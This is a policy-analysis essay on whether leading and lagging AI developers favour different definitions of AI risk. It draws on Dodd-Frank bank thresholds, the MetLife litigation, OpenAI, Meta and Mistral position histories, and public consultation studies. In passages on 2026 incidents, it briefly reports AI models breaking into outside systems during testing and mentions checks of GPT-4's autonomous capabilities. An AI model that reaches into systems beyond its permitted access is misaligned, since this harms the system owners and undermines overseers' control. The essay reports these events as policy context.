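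Banks far above every threshold argue about the formula instead. The largest must hold extra capital, and the amount depends partly on how much they rely on short-term borrowing from financial markets. Regulators currently divide that borrowing by the bank's risk-weighted assets, but they have proposed to stop. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support the change, while JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America have raised concerns. Without the division, a bigger bank scores higher for the same degree of reliance, and JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America are much bigger than the other two. All four are leaders by any ordinary standard, so being a leader wouldn't predict which side a bank took.

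### What the banks' behavior reveals

Banks have an incentive to exaggerate the cost of rules they dislike, so Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, estimated the cost from how banks behaved. Dodd-Frank imposed some duties on banks with $10 billion in assets and others at $50 billion. After it passed in 2010, unusually many banks kept their assets just below those thresholds. Banks had not clustered there before the law, and they did not cluster below round numbers with no legal significance, such as $20 billion and $40 billion.

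The size of the cluster reveals the cost. Suppose crossing the line costs a bank a fraction τ of its profits. A bank that would naturally be slightly above the line can avoid this by shrinking, but it gives up some profitable business. For the bank that is exactly indifferent between shrinking and complying, the paper derives

$$\tau \approx 1-(1+d)\,e^{-d}$$

where *d* is the natural logarithm of the bank's preferred size divided by the threshold. The estimated cost of crossing $50 billion was 0.11% of profits, which gives a *d* of about 0.048. A bank that would otherwise have had $52 billion in assets would therefore shrink to avoid the rules, while one that would have had $53 billion would put up with them.

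This is a small burden. The estimate for crossing $10 billion was higher, at 0.41% of profits, or about $660,000 a year for a bank of that size at the study's average profit rate. Robert Hill, the head of South State, had told the senators that crossing the same line cost his bank over $20 million a year. The study's figure depends on a simplified model of banking and could be too low, but a thirtyfold gap is hard to explain without some exaggeration by the industry. AI companies' estimates of what a definition would cost them deserve similar suspicion.

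The study also simulated the banking market with and without the rules. Banks above $50 billion gained market share under Dodd-Frank, even though they faced the strictest requirements, because medium-sized banks held back their growth and fewer small banks entered. Despite this gain, the big banks' lobbying suggests that they had not wanted the rules. So if a definition of AI risk ends up helping leading developers, that is only weak evidence that they asked for it.

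### MetLife goes to court

Nonbank companies came under the same supervision only if a council of regulators designated them individually. By the end of 2017 the council had designated four: the insurers AIG, MetLife and Prudential, and the lender GE Capital.

MetLife, the largest American life insurer, opposed this label even though it could, in theory, have helped the company borrow at lower interest. Lenders might have taken it as a sign that the government would rescue MetLife in a crisis. MetLife sued in January 2015 and said it was considering breaking up its business to shed the designation, according to Lincoln Daily News' *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'*.

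A federal judge rescinded the designation in March 2016. She found that the council had departed from its own guidance without explanation and had "purposefully omitted" the cost to MetLife, as FindKnowDo's *D.C. District Court Calls FSOC's Review of MetLife's Status "Fatally Flawed"* reports. The Trump administration later dropped the government's appeal. The council itself withdrew its designations of AIG and GE Capital.

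AIG and Prudential never sued (Business Insurance, 2016), but a company can dislike being designated and still decide that a lawsuit isn't worth it. Together with the cluster of banks below the thresholds, the MetLife case is good evidence that financial firms considered designation a burden on balance. It is less certain that leading AI developers would, because bank rules limit how much a bank can lend and pay to its shareholders, while the American AI laws mostly require documents, reports and, in Illinois, audits, which cost a company with billions in revenue very little.

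### When leaders ask for regulation

Some leading AI developers have asked for rules that would cover them, which is the main objection to the view that actors mainly try to stay outside the rules. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Amodei says that Anthropic has favored rules that apply to frontier companies and exempt smaller ones.

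Defenders of the account reply that these companies ask for light or vague rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes AI companies asking for regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation. It also describes proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI for a security partnership in which federal agencies would assess powerful AI systems and share classified intelligence about threats. Such a partnership might well benefit the public, but it would require little of the companies and give them valuable information.

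A company can also ask for a light rule to escape a heavier one. Suppose it expects state laws to cost it $30 million a year, and a single federal law that replaces them would cost $5 million. If it campaigns for the federal law and the law passes, it saves $25 million a year, even if the law does nothing to its competitors. Philip Morris had a similar interest when it insisted that a federal tobacco bill protect it from certain damages under state law.

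The reply is weaker against Altman's proposal, because an agency that can refuse a license has real power over a company. It is also too easy to call a rule light after a company has endorsed it. A fairer test compares the duties a company requests with what it already does voluntarily and with the strictest rule lawmakers were likely to pass anyway. If a company asks for expensive new duties, backed by serious penalties, when lawmakers are unlikely to pass anything stricter, it can't be trying to avoid its own costs. It may expect the rule to hurt its rivals more, or it may believe the danger is real.

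## The view that positions follow beliefs and knowledge

A company may ask for a definition simply because it thinks that definition describes the danger correctly. According to the belief account, actors favor definitions that match what they know and believe about AI, and the effect on their own or their rivals' costs is secondary.

### Why a leader might honestly see more danger

The developer of the most capable model can test it before anyone else has a comparable one. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) describes how OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. Outside experts probed it for information about conventional and unconventional weapons, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, did a preliminary check of whether it could carry out certain actions autonomously. A company with a much weaker model could have run the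 same tests and found little to worry about. Both companies could then report their results honestly, but only the one with the stronger model would want a law about weapons and models that escape human control.

Belief in the danger can also come before the market position. Sam Altman had no AI laboratory to protect in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, when he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and that governments should regulate it. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful have a reason both to fear it and to start building it early. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) predicts that AI could exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, and it cites existential risk as a reason for international inspections. The same expectation might therefore explain both why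 some developers lead and why they fear catastrophe.

Some scientists with no AI product to sell reach similar conclusions. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, signed a 2023 statement with Altman and Amodei that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He is unlikely to be trying to help the AI companies, since in October 2026 he urged people who prioritize safety to leave them. His agreement shows that someone can hold this view without a commercial motive, but not that the companies lack one. Many other academics with nothing to sell disagree with him.

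### How a position can shape a sincere belief

Interests can affect what people believe even when everyone is sincere. In motivated reasoning, people examine unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence, usually without noticing. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues demonstrated a version of this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of students the same file on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and asked them to guess what a judge would award. The plaintiffs guessed higher, even though accurate guesses earned a bonus. When students learned their roles before reading the file, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards.

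Executives at an AI company always know whether it is leading or lagging before they read the evidence on risk. Those at a leading company may find evidence of catastrophic risk persuasive partly because it makes their product sound important, while those at a lagging company may find it weak because acting on it could stop them from catching up. The experiment demonstrates this mechanism but provides little evidence of how strong it is in AI, because students in an hour-long exercise are very different from a company with staff who study these risks full time.

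Hiring can produce the same pattern without changing anyone's mind. Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous but that careful people should build it first would fit well at Anthropic. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated might prefer a company that releases its weights, and someone who thinks nobody should build it will probably join neither. Investors choose companies in much the same way. Even if a founder's old blog posts show that the belief is sincere, the company may have attracted money and staff because that belief suited a profitable strategy. If many employees followed Bengio's advice, the leading companies would lose the people most likely to argue internally for strict definitions, and the companies' positions could change even if no individual's did.

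### Safety language as an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, focus on how safety work affects the law rather than on whether it is sincere. They borrow a framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described in 2003 how the designers of file-sharing networks used code to get around copyright law. Some technologies help companies avoid existing rules, and others help them influence future ones. Yew and Judge put evaluations, the tests companies use to look for dangerous capabilities, in the second group.

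They argue that companies promise to add safeguards once a test shows that a model has reached a certain capability, and that this promise is worth something only if the tests are reliable. But when lawmakers consider binding rules, the companies describe the science of testing as "nascent". OpenAI did so in a 2023 submission to the US government, as did Amodei in 2024, when he wrote about a California bill, SB 1047, that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In their view, funding more research then makes the voluntary promises look more scientific while lawmakers wait for the research to mature.

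Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are ineffective or that the companies are lying. Their evidence is mainly what companies wrote, and it doesn't establish that a legislature weakened a rule as a result. Their closest example is Google's 2021 request that the EU exclude open-source software from its AI Act, which ended up with an exemption. The tests of 2023 and 2024 were immature, so the argument for waiting may have been correct as well as convenient for the companies.

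If a company sincerely thinks it is too early for prescriptive rules, it should want regulators to be able to add them later. A federal bill drafted by Anthropic, which leaked in October 2026, seems to fail that test. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and that evaluators could certify themselves. Yet Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks AI might fully take over its own improvement in the following year. Anyone who thinks so should want rules that officials can update quickly.

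Hashim concludes that business interests seem to have outweighed safety concerns. But he also says a capricious executive branch had targeted Anthropic, and the company may sincerely fear giving such a government the power to block models. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the part of the bill that overrides state laws.

### Did positions move when ranks moved?

A company's statement is evidence of belief only to the extent that a company without the belief would be less likely to make it. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

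$$\frac{P(\text{sincere}\mid\text{statement})}{P(\text{calculating}\mid\text{statement})}=\frac{P(\text{sincere})}{P(\text{calculating})}\times\frac{P(\text{statement}\mid\text{sincere})}{P(\text{statement}\mid\text{calculating})}$$

Suppose a sincerely worried leading developer would ask for a capability threshold 80% of the time, and a purely calculating one would ask 60% of the time. An observer who starts at even odds and then sees the company ask for a threshold should be only 57% confident that it is sincere. If a calculating company would ask just 10% of the time, the observer should be 89% confident.

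Nobody knows these probabilities for a real company, but the timing of changes in its definition of AI risk can help distinguish the explanations. If beliefs drive its position, the company should change its definition after it learns something new about the danger. If competition drives its position, the definition should change after the company's rank or business model does. If the company just wants to be on good terms with the government, it should change its definition when the government changes.

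OpenAI has the best-documented history. Altman's written testimony was for a hearing on 16 May 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). The next statement in the table is the company's submission to the White House (Lehane, 2025). The last two are OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI asked for | Who would be covered |
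|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Licensing or registration to develop and release models | Models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities" |
| March 2025 | A voluntary federal partnership, with protection from state laws on frontier models | American AI companies that choose to take part |
| June 2026 | Mandatory federal evaluation before release, but no power to block a model, plus yearly outside audits | The most capable models and large frontier developers |
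| September 2026 | Mandatory national rules on testing, security and incident reporting | The "handful" of laboratories with the most capable systems |

Whenever OpenAI wanted mandatory rules, it wanted them to cover roughly the same developers. In 2023 it wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold from licenses and audits. In September 2026 it wanted to exempt startups and small developers, and warned against turning frontier safety rules into rules on open weights. The duties it supported changed much more, from a license in 2023 to nothing compulsory in 2025, and then to compulsory rules weaker than a license.

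OpenAI was at or near the front throughout, so a change of rank can't explain either reversal, though its lead did shrink. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which Lehane cited as proof that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Donald Trump returned to office the same month, and OpenAI's submission opens with a quotation from one of his executive orders.

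Of these two changes, the political one explains the retreat better. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, before either change, it argued that such rules should be federal. It asked for purely voluntary federal rules only after the new administration took office. Fortune (2025) found Altman's Senate testimony in May 2025 "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier. The models had become more capable since 2023, so beliefs about dangerous capabilities should have pushed OpenAI towards stricter rules. A sincere fear of losing to China could have outweighed those beliefs. But OpenAI also wanted allied countries to ban Chinese equipment and some Chinese models as security risks, and such bans would have hurt the competitor that had just caught up.

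The return to mandatory rules is harder to explain by politics alone. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) was still asking California to avoid duplicating the EU code of practice. That request demanded little of OpenAI, which had already said it would sign the code and planned to comply. By June 2026 it wanted compulsory evaluations, which went further than the voluntary testing Trump had just asked of companies.

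But OpenAI didn't return to its 2023 position. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman spent that week urging lawmakers not to require government approval for new models. OpenAI's blueprint would also let a developer release a model without penalty if the government missed its deadline for evaluating it, and would override state laws on the same risks.

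OpenAI's explanation in September supports the belief account. Lehane writes that a "recent jump in capabilities" led the company to support some bills it had not endorsed before. AI models, including OpenAI's, had also gotten into outside systems during testing. But The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that these incidents prompted calls for tighter regulation, and that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Because new evidence of danger and new political pressure arrived together, the timing can't show which of them changed OpenAI's position.

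In Lehane's post, OpenAI describes an alignment test before deployment that it introduced for its own model, but doesn't ask Congress to impose the test on anyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, overstates the request by listing mandatory alignment tests before deployment among OpenAI's demands. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, Altman also said that month that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. A real slowdown would be much better evidence of belief than any policy paper, because the company would lose money and perhaps its lead.

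In July 2024, when Meta's Llama models were close to the best available, Mark Zuckerberg published a manifesto for open-source AI that compared it to the Linux operating system. He explained that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue because Meta didn't make its money selling access to models. As Yew and Judge point out, critics dispute whether Llama is open-source at all, and the label could bring Meta lighter duties without the transparency that people expect from open-source software.

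A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. During that year, the Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers, and Meta had set up a new superintelligence laboratory. The more cautious language came after Meta's rank had slipped and its strategy had then begun to change.

This order of events doesn't fit the idea that developers become worried when they see dangerous abilities in their own leading models. The business model is a more natural explanation, because a company that expects to keep its best models closed has less reason to insist that openness is safe. Zuckerberg could also have been reacting to other companies' progress. Either way, Meta's new caution didn't extend to regulation, since it refused that same month to sign the EU's code of practice.

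Mistral has changed its mind least. In the EU talks of 2023, it wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. In June 2026, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to stop competitors from catching up (franceinfo, *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026). That September, he called the American safety debate a cover for rivals' "negligence" and said Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026).

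Mistral maintained its opposition over these three years, even though the political climate changed a great deal. Its business model changed somewhat in 2024, when it began selling closed models alongside its open ones, but its position didn't noticeably change. Mistral was behind the American leaders the whole time, however, so its consistency fits a sincere belief and a follower's interests equally well. In July 2026 Mensch urged businesses to choose open models because closed providers keep their customers' data and compete with them. The argument may be right, but Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, observes that it steers businesses toward Mistral's own products.

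The incidents of 2026 gave Mistral new public evidence, but it didn't move towards the leaders' definition. Mensch's word "negligence" suggests one sincere reason. If a model breaks into another company's systems during a test, someone who concludes that such models are dangerous will want a definition based on capability, while someone who concludes that the testing company was careless will want rules about conduct. Mensch also wants Europe to keep competing at the frontier, and warned in October that it would otherwise be left with "leftovers" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). If Mistral caught up with OpenAI and still opposed rules for the most capable models, that would be much better evidence of belief than its consistency so far.

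## What statements to public consultations show

The histories of OpenAI, Meta and Mistral cover only three companies. Governments that plan rules on AI usually invite public comments, and the replies record what hundreds of organizations said about the same proposal at the same time. The three accounts predict different replies:

| Actor | Rival-burden account | Self-exemption account | Belief account |
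|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Broad coverage if compliance is cheap or some rule is certain; otherwise no rule | No rule, or light duties | A definition built on the dangers its own tests reveal, even if the duties are costly |
| Follower | A line just above its own models, and opposition to repeal | A line just above its own models, and no objection to repeal | A definition built on the harms it knows about, even if that covers its own models |
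| Deployer | Rules on use that smaller deployers can't afford | Duties on model makers | A definition built on failures it sees in use, such as errors and bias |
| Actor with no AI product | No prediction, unless AI competes with its work | No prediction | The same definition as companies with the same evidence |

People with no AI product to sell are useful for comparison. If independent biologists who have seen the same test results want the same definition as the leading developers, commercial interest isn't needed to explain the developers' request, though it may still play a part.

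### Why the replies are hard to interpret

Very few submissions to public consultations come from leading AI developers. The EU's 2024 consultation on general-purpose AI drew almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024). In a later request posted on the website AsktheEU, someone seeking the replies from model providers put their number at 22.

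Suppose that three of the 22 were leaders, and that all three asked for a compute threshold, along with 6 of the 19 followers. If position made no difference, the chance of finding all three leaders among the nine that asked would be

$$\binom{9}{3}\Big/\binom{22}{3}=\frac{84}{1540}\approx 0.055$$

This narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, even though every leader acted the same way and most followers did the opposite. If one leader had acted differently, the chance of a result at least that lopsided would rise to 29%. A bigger consultation wouldn't help much, because it would add followers, deployers and citizens but hardly any leaders.

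Trade associations make it harder to measure developers' views by counting comments. An association may represent a leading developer, several lagging ones and many deployers, so it tends to ask for whatever they can all accept. If a company submits its own comment and belongs to two associations that also comment, its view may be counted three times.

Companies may ask for different things in private than in public. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) cites a *Time* report from June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken its AI rules. A month before that report, Altman had asked the US Senate to require licenses for the most capable models. Much lobbying also takes place in meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory found that corporate interests accounted for 66% of the 2023 meetings about the AI Act with members of the European Parliament and 86%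 of those with high-level Commission officials.

Written submissions can go unpublished. Australia's government received 510 submissions on its 2023 AI discussion paper and published 447, according to *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025). But companies' private and public positions sometimes match. In early 2025, Meta complained of "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper on the draft EU code of practice, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. That July, it openly refused to sign the finished code.

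The hardest problem is separating the effect of a developer's position from those of its size, country and business model, since these go together. If the three current leaders all asked for the same definition, that alone would not show which of these factors explained it. Statistical adjustment for country works only if the leaders are not all from the same country.

### The EU's 2020 consultation

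Tallberg and colleagues come closest to testing the question statistically. They used replies to the European Commission's 2020 White Paper, which set out options for what became the AI Act. Of the 1,216 replies, they dropped 460 that didn't identify the respondent, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU, leaving 505. Businesses and business associations sent about 40% of these, and about a quarter of that group (some 52) worked in technology.

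The Commission had asked respondents to rate a series of items from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Tallberg and colleagues measured each respondent's concern by averaging six ratings, on whether AI might endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody can explain, make it harder to get compensation for harm, or be inaccurate. They measured preferred stringency by averaging six more, on mandatory requirements for training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight and liability. Their regressions predict these averages for each group:

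| Respondents | Concern about AI | Preferred stringency |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organizations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses scored 0.47 points lower than academics on concern and 0.36 points lower on stringency, but the typical business still rated mandatory requirements as important. The true gap may be larger, because many of the other respondents were close to the maximum of 5 and couldn't register much stronger support. A company can also tick "very important" without accepting any specific obligation when the question mentions no fine, audit or threshold.

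The gap fits the self-exemption account, since businesses would have had to pay for the requirements. It fits the belief account equally well, since people who work with AI every day may see less danger in it, or may have chosen the work because they saw less danger. The rival-burden account is about who a rule should cover, which wasn't a topic of these questions.

Technology companies and associations scored about 0.4 points lower on concern than other businesses, but they wanted almost equally strict rules (4.06 against 4.22, a difference that could easily be chance). If belief alone determined what companies asked for, the less worried ones should have wanted clearly laxer rules. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that technology companies may value predictable regulation. But the difference in concern is uncertain (p < 0.10), and technology respondents varied a lot, so this is only weak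 evidence against the belief account.

The researchers also tested whether the strength of a country's AI industry mattered. They measured it with the commercial part of the Global AI Index, which combines 17 indicators such as the number of AI companies per person and the funding of AI startups. As industry strength rose from 0 (weakest) to 10 (strongest), the predicted stringency score for businesses fell from about 4.4 to 4.1. The gap between businesses and everyone else was also wider in countries with stronger AI industries. The researchers had expected this, partly because universities, unions and campaign groups in those countries were more likely to have already encountered AI's harms.

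The index measures the country's strength, not the firm's, so this result doesn't show that leading developers want laxer rules than lagging ones. A French supermarket chain and a French AI laboratory get the same score. Fujitsu, a Japanese company, is listed as a Belgian respondent because it gave a Belgian location. The results would look the same even if the most capable developers within each country wanted stricter rules than their weaker rivals.

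The replies also predate ChatGPT by more than two years. The twelve ratings don't cover compute thresholds, general-purpose models or catastrophic harm, so they show how much regulation the organizations wanted but reveal almost nothing about which definition of AI risk the organizations preferred.

### Who supplies evidence to American regulators

If leading developers know more about the dangers of AI, as the belief account supposes, a consultation is an obvious place to share that knowledge. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence that commenters supply.

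The researchers collected 40 dockets, the official files for proposed rules and requests for information, from 10 US federal agencies, which together had drawn 13,698 comments. They removed comments shorter than two pages, near-identical campaign letters and supplementary attachments, and kept 2,664. A language model then extracted the citations. It scored between 0.81 and 0.86 against a set the researchers had labeled by hand, on a measure that penalizes both missed and false citations, where 1 is perfect.

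The comparison below adjusts for comment length and for organizations that commented repeatedly. Each figure is a multiple of what businesses cited.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2 |
| Civil society organizations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
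| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Some of these differences could be due to chance: those in legal sources cited by universities and government bodies, and in research cited by trade associations. Overall, though, businesses clearly cited less than every other kind of organization, and most of what they cited was websites.

This fits poorly with one theory of regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence by overwhelming officials with technical material. Tran and colleagues find little sign of that in the comments, although they note that companies have other channels, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress. They also suggest that firms and their trade associations divide the work, with firms writing from experience and associations covering the law.

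About half of business comments cited the business's own work. The researchers had expected businesses to do this more than others, but no type of commenter differed reliably from the rest. Just 38 organizations, or 5% of those examined, produced 55% of all self-citations. Ten were businesses, 13 were civil society groups and nine were universities. Among the research works that universities cited, 40% were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. This doesn't match a statement in Tran and colleagues' discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. Of the businesses' self-cited research, 64% hadn't yet passed peer review, though that figure rests on only 117 citations.

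This reveals little about leading developers because the business category groups frontier laboratories with every other kind of company. The website category is also very broad. If a developer links to a technical report on its own site about whether its model can help build a weapon, the link may count as a website and not as research, even though it could be the most relevant evidence in the docket. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know what the cited websites contain. But they estimated a separate self-citation rate for each organization, so a follow-up could compare leading and lagging developers fairly easily.

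More evidence doesn't necessarily bring more influence. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's 2026 analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that when agencies mentioned a public comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025, the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. The archive kept by NITRD, a federal program for computing research, holds 10,068 replies. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort all of them by type of organization and by "worldview", with up to two of six worldview labels for each comment. They counted 16 comments from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from civil society, and discarded 485 as too vague or off-topic.

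None of these groups matches the division between leading and lagging developers. Big Tech includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but also Uber, Verizon and Lockheed Martin. Venture capital firms count as Small Tech. Civil society includes every trade association, along with deployers such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo, so its totals combine banks that use AI with charities that campaign against it.

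The worldview labels also may not reflect what the companies believe. The researchers told the model to classify a comment as "National Security Hawk" if it stressed American leadership in international competition. But the administration had announced that American leadership was the purpose of the plan, so any company hoping to persuade it had a good reason to use that language. A second language model agreed on about 85% of the labels in an initial check, but this shows only that the method is fairly consistent.

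The study also includes a close reading of 45 of the comments, which is more useful. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American companies that sell access to closed models, and both were at or near the frontier when they wrote to the same administration in the same weeks. OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state rules would slow innovation. Anthropic wanted the government to require developers, including Anthropic, to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks. It also wanted stricter export controls, which would burden Chinese rivals. Meta, which released its models' weights, agreed with OpenAI about state laws.

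The best evidence in any of the consultations concerns only a few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leaders with the same business model, asked for different things, while a leader and an open-weight developer asked for much the same thing. Whether a company leads or lags can't by itself explain this. Carvão and colleagues conclude that industry positions vary with business model, size and perceived strategic advantage. The contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that positions also vary with belief, or at least with the kind of people each company hires.

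A few comments addressed what a definition should measure. Andreessen Horowitz objected to "complex compliance regimes based on the math that an engineer uses", which sounds like a complaint about compute thresholds, and wanted the law to punish harmful uses instead. A wish to avoid immediate costs doesn't explain the objection very well, because a high threshold would exempt nearly all the startups the firm invests in. The firm may be thinking of the costs its startups would face once they grow, or it may believe that regulating models is a mistake.

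IBM asked for controls on the riskiest uses and a clear division of duties between developers and deployers. That would suit a company that builds models but is well behind the frontier, though many people with no model to sell also think that harm depends on use. Johnson & Johnson, a deployer, wanted voluntary standards for everyone. Under the self-exemption account, a deployer would push duties onto model makers, but a company that expects no compulsory rules has no need to do so.

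Two other analyses used the same archive. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, looked at 755 comments from organizations and academics. It found the commenters split between those who wanted faster innovation and those who wanted stronger federal guardrails. Many favored a risk-based framework with safeguards for high-risk uses, which is closer to the EU's rules on applications than to a threshold for frontier models.

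*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the concerns of different commenters on the White House's AI plan. It used topic modeling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Individuals wrote mostly about how AI would affect people's lives, while other groups were more concerned with AI development. The final plan most resembled the private sector's comments. This doesn't prove that companies persuaded the White House, which had ordered the removal of barriers to AI development before it asked for comments.

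### Open weights and the EU's general-purpose models

A consultation on one disputed part of the definition of AI risk could reveal more than a general one. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked whether models with widely available weights needed special rules. In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) sorted the 326 comments by type of author: 241 individuals, 30 firms, 25 research organizations, 17 nonprofits, nine business associations and four others.

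Aaronson studied how the NTIA consulted people, and didn't code what each commenter wanted. She notes that most commenters supported openness, many with reservations about its risks. The NTIA's final report included no summary of the comments. The agency had asked 52 questions, and most people answered only one or two, so two developers' comments may address hardly any of the same questions. Aaronson also found that 81 of the individual commenters were anonymous. Some may have worked for AI companies, and at least a few hinted that they did.

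Imbue, itself an AI company, reviewed the comments on an earlier NTIA request about AI accountability. Corporations generally wanted self-regulation, or else regulation as narrow as possible, while nonprofits and academics wanted enforceable legal standards. Tallberg and colleagues measured the same division in Europe. Neither finding shows whether leading and lagging developers differ.

The EU has asked the most relevant questions. In April 2025, the European Commission invited comments on guidelines to clarify the key concepts in its rules for general-purpose models (*Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Outsiders have had trouble obtaining replies to such consultations. The form for the 2024 consultation promised a summary based on aggregated data (copy from the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis, 2024), so somebody had to file a request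 for the 22 providers' replies. Lanamäki, a researcher at the University of Oulu in Finland, filed a similar request in *Stakeholder consultations on AI guidelines* (2025).

The Commission did release an analysis of nearly 400 replies on two other questions, the definition of an AI system and the list of banned practices. Industry sent 47.2% of them and citizens 5.74%, according to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics* (Loehr, 2022), a master's thesis from Lund University, used computer-assisted text analysis to estimate how much interest groups shaped the AI Act through the consultation.

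None of these studies groups respondents by how advanced their AI is, and no other published study appears to have done so. The consultation evidence shows that businesses want lighter rules than academics and campaigners do, but it is still unclear whether leading and lagging developers favor different definitions of AI risk.

### A study that would test position directly

Much of the raw material is already public. A researcher could take the Action Plan archive, the NTIA comments and the other dockets that Tran and colleagues collected, and keep only comments from companies that had trained a general-purpose model by the date they commented. Two people would read each comment, ideally with the company's name removed, and record the quantity, cut-off and regulated unit the company asked for and the harms it wanted covered. They would need to code silence separately, since a company that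 never mentions thresholds hasn't opposed them.

Language models could do the first pass, as long as people can check the result. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui et al., 2026) presents a suitable tool, built for another EU consultation, on online consumer protection. The tool processed 4,322 submissions and attached exact quotations to its topic labels, more than 20,000 in all, so readers can trace every label to the original text.

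The researcher would then measure how many months each company trailed the best model *on the day it commented*, using a public index such as Epoch AI's. Today's ranking would misclassify companies such as Meta, which was much closer to the front in 2024. With several comments from each company over time, a simple model would be

$$y_{it}=\alpha_i+\gamma_t+\beta\,\text{gap}_{it}+\delta\,\text{open}_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

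Here *y* is 1 if company *i* asked at time *t* for rules that cover only the most capable models, and 0 if it asked for something else. α accounts for everything fixed about the company, such as its home country, and γ accounts for whatever changed for all companies at once, such as a new president. "Gap" is the number of months behind the leader, "open" is whether the company releases its best weights, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

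The coefficient β measures how a company's request changes as it moves ahead or falls behind. If followers want the line above their own models, whether to avoid the rules or to burden the leaders, β should be positive, because a company that falls behind starts to benefit from such a line. If the companies closest to the frontier are the first to see serious danger there, β should be negative. A value near zero would suggest that position matters little once business model and politics are accounted for.

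This design has weaknesses. Companies change rank slowly, so β would depend on a few cases, such as Meta's decline and DeepSeek's rise. A new president may also treat some companies differently from others, as Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration shows, and γ can't account for that. The model also can't distinguish the wish to avoid rules from the wish to burden rivals, since both make β positive.

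Governments could solve that last problem by asking every developer in a consultation to rank the same few options: a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, one of 10^26, and no rule. If a company whose largest training run used 10^25.5 FLOP ranked the higher threshold above no rule, that would suggest it wanted to burden the leaders, since it would be exempt either way. Some companies would misstate their preferences because officials would read the answers. But a company that had publicly ranked a threshold above no rule would find it harder to lobby for repeal afterwards.

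## How the EU defined general-purpose AI and systemic risk

The EU rewrote its rules on general-purpose AI several times between 2021 and 2023. Each version would have put the costs on different companies, so the drafting history shows what companies and governments asked for when the wording affected them. The European Commission's original proposal had no category for general-purpose AI. The Council, where national governments negotiate, and the European Parliament added one later (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025).

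| Stage | Wording | Developers of general-purpose models covered |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021, Commission proposal | Duties depend on a system's intended use | Only those that sell a system for a high-risk use |
| November 2021, Council draft | Offering a general-purpose system doesn't by itself trigger the law | As before; whoever gives the system a high-risk purpose has the duties |
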